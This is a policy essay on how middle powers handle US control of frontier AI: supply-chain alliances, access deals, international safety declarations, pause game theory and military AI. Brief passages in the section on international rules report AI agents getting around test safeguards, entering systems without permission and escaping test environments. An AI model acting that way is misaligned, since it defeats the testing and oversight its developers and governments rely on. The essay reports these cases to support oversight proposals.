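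The Pax Silica declaration isn't binding. American officials describe the group as a way to map supply chains, invest together, and protect sensitive technology and important infrastructure, from mineral refining to data centres. Its implicit purpose is to rely less on China. The most concrete project is a proposed industrial zone of about 4,000 acres in the Philippines. In May 2026 the head of the Philippine agency responsible for the site said the United States had asked for the zone to operate under American law and for its staff to have diplomatic immunity, and that his government had refused. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, denied seeking immunity.

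Winter-Levy and Leicht see the group as a step in the right direction because it exchanges American technology for help with the supply chain. A Japanese equipment maker or an Indian refinery could gain from the investment, and members would be better prepared if China cut off minerals. But the group gives them little protection against Washington. Its declaration does not guarantee access to AI models, and in June 2026 the American order treated Japan and Britain, both founding members, the same as countries that had never joined.

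The European Union, Germany and Greece signed on 23 June, while that order was still in force. That was an obvious time to ask for something in return. They may have asked privately, but there is no public sign that they got anything, and the order's withdrawal a week later seems to have had other causes. The text is non-binding, so members have not given up their chokepoints by signing it. But each joint investment gives them more to lose if they later withhold supplies from the United States, and mapping the supply chain together shows American officials where the United States is vulnerable and what to replace first.

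### Adopting foreign models quickly

Leicht and Ball argue that middle powers can lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies, since they have working institutions and don't have to win a race to build it. In their view, a government would have to secure contracts for access, reorganise its public services, and find a profitable position in the AI economy. It would also have to decide how to support citizens if income moves from workers to the owners of capital, and from its own economy to the countries that build AI. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* gives more modest examples for Britain and Canada, such as automating farm work and making shipbuilding more productive.

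Much of the burden falls on workers and public services rather than on a research budget. Leicht told Reed that countries should make their labour markets more flexible, so that people can move to tasks where humans are still better than AI. He thinks laws that protect existing jobs would delay unemployment and then make it worse, because protected firms would lose to foreign competitors. He may be right, but a government would find it very hard to persuade voters who are already worried about AI to accept more flexible labour markets.

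Rapid adoption also makes a cut-off more harmful, so its supporters want guarantees of continued access. Leicht suggests that governments offer American companies cheap or reliable electricity for data centres in exchange for contracts that guarantee access to their best models. A company that broke the contract would lose power to a data centre it had paid to build. Forethought makes a similar proposal, and adds that if a country used AI heavily and owned shares in AI companies, those companies would have more to lose by abandoning it.

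All of these measures bind or influence the company, but the order of June 2026 came from the government. Leicht answers that technology firms with large foreign investments would lobby against such an order. They probably would, and their lobbying might shorten the next order, but it seems unlikely to prevent one if American security officials were sufficiently alarmed.

What a country gives up for access also matters. In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, the economist Caffarra (2026) objects to the idea that Europe should give almost anything for access, including energy and permitting incentives for American cloud companies. *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (Caffarra, 2026) attacks Leicht's proposal to combine European industrial data and expertise with American models, which Caffarra fears would hand over the knowledge that makes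 Europe's factories valuable. Leicht has also warned about selling data too early, so they disagree mainly about whether a careful contract can avoid that danger.

Governments may not need to spend much to attract data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt American data centre and found that a one-year delay would cost it about $550 million over its lifetime, more than a doubling of its electricity price would. They estimate that a typical project takes 22 months from approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Cutting a year from Germany's wait would be worth more to a data-centre company than most subsidies, at little public expense. Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise governments to work on permits and grid connections rather than spend money.

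The Emirates have gone furthest in this direction, with fast construction, abundant capital and close alignment with the United States. Chatham House describes such alignment as quick and stable but warns that the junior partner has few options if its patron's priorities change. Alignment also carries physical risks. During the 2026 war, the Iranian military publicly threatened OpenAI's data centre in the Emirates.

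In October 2026, Germany's government signed a declaration of intent with Nvidia on AI for industrial machines and robots (Daws 2026, *Germany and NVIDIA sign industrial AI declaration in Berlin*). Malaysia has courted both American and Chinese investors, a strategy that Winter-Levy and Leicht call hedging. The American licensing rule of November 2026 makes this strategy much harder.

Caudron, in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, wants Europe to separate adoption from the frontier entirely and aim for the most useful models rather than the most powerful. He also argues that no superpower could use AI to dominate others without bringing down the world order, itself included. That may be true of an extreme attack, but the June order was a much smaller act, and the world order easily survived it. Leicht's warning about an "underpowered" economy applies to his proposal. If a government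 steers its companies towards domestic or open models for independence, and the best models turn out to matter, those companies will lose business to competitors who use them.

### Carnegie's four scenarios

Which strategy suits a country depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and his co-authors based their October 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment on this idea. They describe four possible worlds, which differ in how fast AI progresses and how large the frontier premium is. In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the premium is large.

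| Scenario | Progress | Frontier premium | Strategy likely to work best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Hold a chokepoint that secures access; pool resources if that fails |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Adopt quickly, using whichever models are cheap and reliable |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Negotiate access, and use the extra time to build up chokepoints |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Adopt at a manageable pace; modest national models are affordable |

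The study itself recommends a chokepoint, or some other form of mutual dependence, for Chokepoint World. The other recommendations in the table follow from what each strategy costs and how it fails. For example, a national model a few months behind the leaders is good enough when the premium is small, but that is also when it is least necessary, because other countries' cheap models are good enough too.

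A single country can be in more than one of these worlds, since the frontier premium is small for Marland's tax office and large for its electricity company. Speed also matters more for some uses than others. Leicht pointed out to Reed that a lead of a few months in discovering a new material means little if the factory takes two years to start production. He expects such leads to matter more as companies automate their factories and laboratories.

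Winter-Levy and his co-authors say chokepoints are valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in the futures that are worst for middle powers. The Dutch experience is a reason for some caution, because a government may not be able to use a valuable asset in a dispute. But a chokepoint will at least earn money in the milder scenarios, whereas a failed $500 billion developer would leave mostly debts and ageing chips.

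They also advise keeping options open without waiting for certainty. They cite Taiwan, which invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s, long before it was clear how much the industry would matter.

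## Rules for frontier AI: national law, international agreement and American refusal

A country without a frontier developer can also try to regulate the models that others build. It can pass laws for anyone who sells or uses AI within its borders and press other governments for international rules. By late 2026 many middle powers were doing both, though few of their laws imposed any duty on the companies that train the models. The Trump administration still rejected global governance of AI, as Kratsios had in New Delhi, but it had begun to control American models itself.

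### The case for international rules

The clearest official statement of the middle powers' case is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. Leaders and ministers from twenty countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, signed it in September, along with the president of the European Commission. A day later the count was 21 countries, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

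The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, help with verification, and call governments together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

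They argue that the risks of frontier AI cross borders, that a few companies in other countries make the models, and that people who bear a risk should have a say in how it is managed. They point to recent cases of AI systems getting around test safeguards and entering real systems without permission. Schwab and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed nineteen events in July 2026 in which AI agents took unauthorized actions during testing.

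The claim about borders is strong for some risks and weak for others. If a chatbot gives children in Marland bad advice, Marland can ban it. But if a criminal abroad uses a foreign model to attack Marland's power grid, its laws reach neither the criminal nor the developer. Marland needs another government to require safeguards before the developer releases the model. A country can deal by itself with many of the harms that worry voters, such as unfair hiring software.

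The claim about having a say is less clear. People who live downwind of a foreign chemical plant have a good claim to be heard, but a less obvious claim to a veto. Middle powers have not always given other countries much of a say either. Eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its 2024 treaty on AI. Five were Latin American, the rest were rich, and none came from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia.

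### The American reply

Kratsios and other American officials say that international rules would slow adoption, protect established companies and take decisions away from elected governments.

The point about adoption is a fairly weak objection to rules for frontier developers. If testing before release delays the newest model by a month, a hospital can keep using its current one in the meantime. The delay matters more to people who defend computer networks, who may need the newest model before attackers get something similar. Testing could also speed up adoption if distrust is holding people back, and Kratsios himself named a lack of public trust as an obstacle in the United States.

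The evidence on established companies is mixed. The Washington Times (2026) reported that OpenAI supported an order on testing that the White House drafted in 2026, while Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, a former White House adviser, opposed it. That is roughly what one would expect if testing suits the leading companies and burdens those trying to catch up, but xAI and Meta are not small firms. In November, smaller firms including Mistral, Cohere and Synthesia signed a French declaration in favour of independent testing, while Google and Meta did not. A threshold based on computing power would exempt most start-ups anyway.

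Self-government is the best of the three arguments. American voters can remove a president who regulates badly but not the head of an international agency. Kenyans can remove neither, yet decisions made in Washington already affect which models they can use. A treaty is also compatible with self-government if each country's own institutions agree to it. The objection would be decisive against a body that could overrule a government without its consent, but the September statement does not propose one.

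### What twenty jurisdictions have written into their rules

For their August 2026 mapping, Schwab and colleagues read the rules of their twenty AI middle powers, one of which is the European Union. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers went through statutes, official guidance, national strategies and draft laws, and rejected summaries and news reports as sources. They looked for provisions on general-purpose AI in four areas:

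- assessing risks to a whole system, sector or society
- evaluating models, or verifying what developers say about them
- prohibiting particular uses, abilities or outcomes, and detecting breaches
- reporting serious incidents

They recorded each provision's legal force and who had to comply. They left an entry blank only after they had finished a search, found nothing and shown the results to an outside expert on the jurisdiction.

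| Finding | Result |
|---|---|
| Jurisdictions with provisions in at least three of the four areas | 16 of 20 |
| Jurisdictions with provisions in all four | 11 of 20 |
| Jurisdictions with more than one provision in every area | 5 of 20 |
| Share of provisions that are in binding law | 22 percent |
| Jurisdictions outside the EU with a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models | 0 |

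The 22 percent figure counts every provision equally, so a government that publishes ten guidance papers lowers its own share without weakening its laws. The count also excludes defence, national security and companies' voluntary promises, so the Seoul commitments do not appear. The zero is more informative because it doesn't depend on how many strategy papers governments wrote.

Most binding duties fall on the companies, platforms and public bodies that buy or use AI. Prohibitions target uses of AI nearly four times as often as they target its abilities. A ban on using AI to make fake intimate pictures, for example, lets the police act after somebody has made one. A ban on releasing any model that can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent would apply before anyone was hurt, but someone would first have to test the model. Almost none of the evaluation bodies in the sample has the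 power to act on what it finds.

Given these results, the American complaint about adoption is stronger against the middle powers' existing laws than against the frontier rules they are asking for. When a clinic in São Paulo or Seoul has to document its use of a chatbot, the extra work falls on the clinic rather than on the chatbot's developer in San Francisco.

### The EU AI Act and Leicht's objection

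The European Union is the exception. Its AI Act of 2024 regulates general-purpose models as a separate category and places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers anywhere in the world must evaluate such models if they want to sell them in the Union.

European officials hope that companies will apply these standards everywhere, as many did with the Union's data-protection law. Schwab and colleagues describe Christoph's argument that AI is different. Firms that rebuilt their databases for Europe had no reason to keep a second, laxer set for other markets, but an AI company can sell the same model everywhere and give only its European customers the full documentation. Iradukunda argued in 2025 that the safety measures in the Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to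 the model itself, and that customising a model for each market is expensive. Iradukunda seems right about safeguards built into a model, while Christoph is probably right about paperwork. If a developer makes its model refuse to help with nerve agents to satisfy Brussels, people in Marland benefit too, though they may never see the test results.

Leicht thinks middle powers can't constrain frontier developers by regulation and harm themselves by trying. On his account, the EU has repeatedly delayed implementing the AI Act, and enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile. In his view, no international agreement can bind an American government that regards control of its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. Europe could regulate foreign technology more easily when few people in Washington were paying attention, which is no longer the case. He advises middle powers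 to regulate how people use AI.

Schwab and colleagues concede that middle powers acting individually cannot write treaties that constrain frontier laboratories. But they think these governments can build what such treaties would need, including common definitions, testing bodies and channels for reporting incidents. They also argue that governments can fill many gaps in their own laws without waiting for international agreement on which AI abilities to prohibit.

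The data can't settle whether middle powers have leverage over AI developers. The absence of binding evaluation duties outside the European Union fits Leicht's view that they have little, but it also means that almost no other government has tried to impose such duties. The Union has a far larger market than any single middle power, so even if its duties succeed, that would not prove that Brazil or Canada could do the same.

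### How American practice changed

President Trump planned to sign an order on AI testing on 21 May 2026, with technology executives present. He cancelled the event because he disliked the text, and told reporters he didn't want anything to "get in the way of that lead" over China and everybody else, PBS reported. He signed a milder version on 2 June without a ceremony.

Trump's executive order directs officials to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then volunteer such models for government testing for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, quotes a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises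 mandatory licensing.

An earlier draft allowed 90 days. The industry reportedly feared that such a long period would delay products, or keep companies from sharing models with allied countries that do their own safety testing. King & Spalding, another law firm, describes the 30 days as coming before public release. The difference matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which may have to wait until the American officials' 30 days are over if the period comes before release to trusted partners.

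The order was a modest step on its own. A government centre known as CAISI already had voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release, a process that Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) traces to the Biden administration. The White House denied that it was overseeing models, saying that oversight would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off foreign users. OpenAI soon limited the release of GPT-5.6, reportedly at the government's request. Chatham House calls this a shift towards "ad hoc government control". That description is fair because the published framework was voluntary and the most forceful measures fell outside it.

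An ad hoc system has some of the faults that American officials find in global rules. A company can plan a release around a test and deadline it knows about, but Anthropic had no such warning in June. Ad hoc control also suits an administration that prefers bilateral deals, because officials can treat each company and ally differently.

Not all American authorities share the White House's approach. California and New York have passed laws on frontier models. According to Pillsbury, members of both parties in Congress published a draft in early June that would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state laws. The Justice Department, meanwhile, joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

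The companies also disagree with one another. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed. In September Trump met several executives, who signed an agreement mostly about regulating themselves. He was still publicly playing down the risks of AI that month, according to CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026), although his officials controlled who could use particular models.

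### The United Nations and Bridgetown

The United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which Kratsios had criticised in New Delhi, first met in July 2026. It is a discussion forum open to every country, and a separate scientific panel supplies evidence. Chatham House warned beforehand that global rules were a "non-starter" without the United States and its AI companies.

Even so, governments' interest in AI grew quickly. At the General Assembly in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). An increase this large is hard to dismiss, even though mentioning AI in a speech is easy.

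At a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate and verify their risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). But Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so his successor will have to get governments to develop the framework.

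Guterres also asked for more openness about near misses, meaning failures that could have caused serious harm but didn't. An international system could help here. Gomez and colleagues, whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, compared California's frontier law with the EU AI Act and found no duty to report near misses. If an AI agent escapes its test environment in California and does no damage, Kenya's government may never hear about it.

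The Bridgetown summit's declaration was mainly about building AI capacity in the Global South. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that it asked governments, companies and foundations to invest more in this. Participants proposed regional pools of GPUs. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Some countries that want a say in how frontier AI is governed plainly want to build and use it themselves at least as much.

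### The Paris Call

Emmanuel Macron hosted about fifty leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, many of them by video. Unlike the statement from his February 2025 summit, the resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security deals directly with frontier models. It covers dangerous misuse, growing autonomy and loss of control.

Published lists of the Paris declaration's signatories differ because governments kept joining. The Canadian prime minister's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies. A day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but listed only nine companies, omitting Japan's Sakana AI. The French and Dutch copies also call for urgent results on "verification", a word missing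 from that passage in the Canadian copy.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed Macron's Paris Call. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

The developers' most specific promise is to build ways to shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use. They also promise to disclose known risks. Their promise on outside testing is much weaker: they will support it only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices". The September statement had called for mandatory testing. France, Britain and Japan were not on that statement's first list of signatories but signed the softer Paris text. Germany, Australia and Singapore signed in September but were not on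 the Paris list of 10 November.

The signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this promise depends on the authorities having standards. Outside the European Union, none of the jurisdictions in the August mapping obliges developers to evaluate their models, so in most of them the promise adds little for now. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak. It has no deadlines and no shared limits on risk, so outsiders will find it harder to check than the Seoul commitments.

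### The Manchester Compact

In September, British prime minister Andy Burnham pitched Britain as an "honest broker" for a global AI agreement, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November he named the plan the Manchester Compact. He hopes the G20 group of large economies will agree to it during Britain's presidency in 2027.

Burnham said AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement, which he called "a dangerous tipping point". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the public should have confidence that AI serves good purposes. The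 fourth is an aspiration that no inspector could test, but the other three could become obligations if someone writes the details. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meeting in Miami.

The institute told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). His government has put another £500 million into testing frontier models and improving cyber defences, and has offered other countries the institute's expertise. That offer could help a country like Kenya more than the compact would, because Kenya would not have to wait for the G20 to agree.

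Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants an international agreement before a British AI law, though members of Parliament are pressing for stronger oversight at home. A reasonable argument for this order is that a British law would cover only companies that do business in Britain, and they might release their best models elsewhere first. But the G20 includes the United States and China, and either could hold up an agreement for years. Britain would also be asking other governments to accept duties that it has not yet put into its own law.

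| Proposal | Date in 2026 | Governments behind it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 21 September | 20 at first, plus the European Commission | None |
| Paris Call | 9 November | 6 at first, 9 a day later | None |
| Guterres's framework | 23 November | Not yet drafted; addressed to all UN members | Within a year |
| Manchester Compact | 30 November | United Kingdom | During its 2027 G20 presidency |

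None of the four is legally binding. India, Brazil and South Korea are not on the published list for either text that governments have signed.

### Limits on superintelligence

Middle powers could also press for a limit on superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning and research group, called for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and the public supports it. The September 2026 statement by middle powers stops well short of a ban, but its signatories want an institution that could convene governments when models cross a threshold.

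Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to argue that stopping could be in a great power's own interest, against the usual objection that no great power would stop while its rival continued. Two of them have posts at the Future of Life Institute, so they are not neutral, but their assumptions are explicit enough to test.

In the model, two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and pausing carries none. A catastrophe harms both states, whichever causes it. The best choice depends on how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain the technology is, and how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning safely.

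Suppose, for simplicity, that the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and a state that races alone is sure to win unless there is a catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −C. If both states pause, each has an even chance of winning safely later, which is worth 0.5. A state that breaks the pause and races alone has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, so its expected payoff is 0.85 − 0.15C. This is less than 0.5 only if C is more than about 2.3, so the pause holds if both governments think a catastrophe would be more than about 2.3 times as bad as a safe win would be good.

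If the rival is already racing, joining the race is worth 0.425 − 0.15C and pausing is worth −0.15C. The danger is the same either way, so racing is always the better choice, which is the usual objection to pausing. But in the full model, a state that pauses may still win, so a government that fears catastrophe enough might pause even if its rival is racing.

Roussel and colleagues describe four possible situations. Both governments pause if they fear catastrophe enough, and both race if neither does. In between, both may want a joint pause but not trust each other to keep it, or the leader may pause while the laggard races to catch up. A smaller prize for winning and moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence both make a pause easier to sustain.

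The results are sensitive to the 15 percent figure, which comes from surveys that asked AI researchers about several kinds of bad outcome. If the risk were 5 percent, a pause would hold in the simplified case only if a catastrophe were nine times as bad as victory is good, up from 2.3 times. The assumption that pausing removes the risk entirely is also generous, because a pause gives researchers time to make AI safe but can't guarantee that they succeed. If a pause only cut the risk from 15 to 5 percent, the ratio needed in the simplified case would be 3.75.

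The model doesn't include middle powers, but it helps explain their position. A country that can't win the race would still suffer in a catastrophe, so it has more reason than either competitor to want both to stop. It would also lose something if they stopped, since medicines, for example, would arrive later. American officials could fairly say that such a country can easily favour stopping because it has no chance of winning.

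Middle powers would have the most influence if the great powers both wanted a pause but distrusted each other. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an agreement that suited both sides might never be reached if there were no way to verify it. Countries that test models, or make the memory and manufacturing equipment needed for AI chips, could help check for cheating. But better inspection would make little difference if Washington or Beijing thought the race was worth the danger.

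## Military uses: where the two sides part and where they agree

Governments discuss military AI separately from civilian AI, and the EU AI Act exempts military systems. The United States opposes binding rules for military AI too, but here several middle powers agree with it, including some that are arming quickly.

### What frontier models add to military power

Armed forces want AI to attack and defend computer networks, analyze intelligence, plan operations, and control weapons without a human operator. Only some of these uses depend on the best models.

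Of the military uses, hacking depends most on frontier models, as the British tests of December 2026 showed. An attacker with a model six months ahead might disable an enemy's railways or air defences just before an invasion.

The advantage of a better model is less clear in intelligence and planning. Armies collect far more photographs and intercepted calls than their analysts can study, and even a mediocre model can sort them and translate the calls. A better model would presumably detect more and suggest better plans, but there is little public evidence of how much this helps in a war.

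Autonomous weapons identify, select and attack targets without human intervention, according to the United Nations definition in JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). They mostly use small models that can run on a drone's own computer, because jamming can cut its radio link. A middle power can therefore build them without a frontier developer. AI-assisted weapons have already appeared in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

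Suppose Marland's army has 2,000 attack drones, each with a small model that can recognise a tank. Its headquarters uses an American frontier model to search satellite photographs. If Washington cut off foreign users, as it did in June 2026, the drones would still work. But the headquarters would have to rely on human analysts or an older model, and would probably find fewer tanks for the drones to attack.

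### The argument that a lead could upset the balance of power

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known case for treating frontier AI as a military prize. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, a data company that has sold its services to the Pentagon.

They see superintelligence as a way to speed up all later military invention rather than as one more weapon. They distinguish two degrees of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could defeat its rivals without affecting nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also make its rivals' nuclear weapons useless. Its AI might locate every submarine and mobile missile launcher, or run a missile defence that stopped any retaliation.

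Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to pre-emptively sabotage one another's most threatening AI projects by hacking or even bombing data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

For a lead to be decisive, AI has to produce military breakthroughs, one state has to get them well before the others, and it has to turn them into working weapons before its rivals respond. The hacking tests give some support to the first condition. The other two are more doubtful. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against methods devised by a superintelligence. Other analysts expect spies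 to steal any advantage. New ideas also have to go through procurement and production. A navy that learned how to track submarines would still need years to build and install the sensors, and its rivals could use that time to respond.

Technology also decides fewer wars than this argument implies. The United States spent an estimated $2.3 trillion on the war in Afghanistan and had far better equipment than the Taliban, who retook the country in 2021. In most wars, governments commit only part of their resources, and the side that cares more can outlast the stronger one. This is a good reason to doubt that the best models would let Washington or Beijing win every conflict. It is a weaker answer to the nuclear argument, because determination doesn't help much if a country's deterrent no longer works.

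Such a breakthrough would endanger some middle powers before the superpowers. A reliable way to track submarines would threaten Britain's deterrent first, because all of Britain's nuclear weapons are on submarines, while the United States also has bombers and missiles in silos. British ministers may want early warning of this even if they think it unlikely. Rendall and colleagues add that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quicker to fire in a crisis.

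Sabotage is a more immediate worry for countries that host American data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues advise putting AI infrastructure far from cities, which is awkward for governments trying to attract it. Iran's threat against OpenAI's site in the Emirates showed that a host country can become a target in a war between other countries.

### The Pentagon and its suppliers

In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered officials to add a clause permitting "any lawful use" to contracts for AI services. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

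The Pentagon reasonably argues that elected governments, rather than companies, should decide how soldiers use lawful equipment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that frontier models were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. A general could accept that engineering claim without agreeing that a supplier should have a veto.

American courts have disagreed about the dispute. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full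 court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

That argument should interest every foreign defence ministry. If the Pentagon cannot safely depend on an American company that might alter or limit its model, Marland's army has more reason to worry, because it would depend on both the company and the American government, which can order the company to stop serving foreigners.

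The Pentagon is also reorganising its drone programmes. DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets a target of 1 October 2027 for a new command to begin operating. The command will unite efforts now spread across the department. The Pentagon had already requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget.

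### How middle powers are arming

No middle power has announced spending on that scale, though comparisons are rough because governments count military AI differently. In 2025 Britain promised more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" meant to connect sensors and weapons by 2027. France's armed forces ministry set up its own AI agency with a budget of about €300 million a year. In the early 2020s India's defence ministry set aside 100 crore rupees (roughly $12 million) a year for military AI projects, although spending on drones is budgeted separately.

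European members of NATO use both American and European suppliers. In March 2025 NATO bought the Maven Smart System, which uses language models to help commanders make sense of battlefield data, from the American company Palantir. France has instead made an agreement with Mistral for its armed forces. The German company Helsing, which makes attack drones, also works with Mistral. The agreement gives France a model that Washington cannot switch off, but one less capable than the leading American models. Using a weaker model is a bigger risk in cyber defence than in sorting documents.

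South Korea has a particular reason to automate its armed forces, which shrank by about a fifth in six years, to roughly 450,000 troops in 2025, mainly because there are fewer young men to conscript. Machines could take over some guard duty and reconnaissance along the border with North Korea. There is little public information about how much the South Korean military uses American frontier models.

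India wants to rely less on foreign suppliers. *India and the Global LAWS Debates*, a brief from the New Delhi defence institute IDSA, links the country's diplomatic position on autonomous weapons to "safeguarding technological independence and defence readiness". India has nonetheless bought the Harop, an Israeli weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target, so its independence from American technology depends partly on Israel.

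Israel builds advanced autonomous weapons but has also relied heavily on American AI. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models in March 2024 was nearly 200 times what it had been before the Hamas attack of October 2023. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services for an Israeli military unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was using its cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft did this without an order from the American government. A supplier that objects to what a close American ally is doing can therefore cut off the ally's access, a power the Pentagon refused to let Anthropic have.

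### The summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands began a separate series of summits on military AI in 2023, with South Korea as co-host. None of the resulting texts is binding.

| Summit | Text | Countries endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to action | about 60 | yes | yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for action | 61 | yes | no |
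| A Coruña, February 2026 | Statement of principles | 35 | no | no |

At The Hague, the American government also proposed its own political declaration on responsible military use. It was then trying to lead on voluntary rules. Three years later, in Spain, it declined to endorse a voluntary text that asked governments to keep humans responsible for AI-powered weapons, test them properly and maintain clear chains of command.

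The American refusal to sign in Spain fits the administration's general dislike of international AI governance, but many other countries did not sign either. Reuters reported that 85 countries attended the summit, so 50 of them did not sign. Britain, Canada, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine signed. India does not seem to have endorsed any of the three texts, and Israel attended the first summit but did not sign.

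In A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Each government would prefer all armies to be careful, but fears that only its own will be. Many of the governments that signed the principles were also buying autonomous weapons, which the principles did not prevent. Kenya will host the next summit in April 2027.

### The Geneva decision on autonomous weapons

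Talks on binding rules take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols for particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one member can block a proposal. At the previous review conference, in 2021, Russia and the United States held up progress towards binding limits, according to Arms Control Today's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*. The members agreed only to ten more days of expert discussion the following year.

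By 2026 most members of the convention supported a treaty. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 states willing to negotiate from a draft that experts had been developing under a Dutch chair. Seventy of them belonged to the convention, making up 55 percent of its members. A larger group of 130 states had at some point supported a binding agreement in general, which is easier than accepting a particular draft.

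In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol by the end of that year's process. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, notes that the seven countries did not specify what the protocol should forbid. They first wanted agreement to start negotiating.

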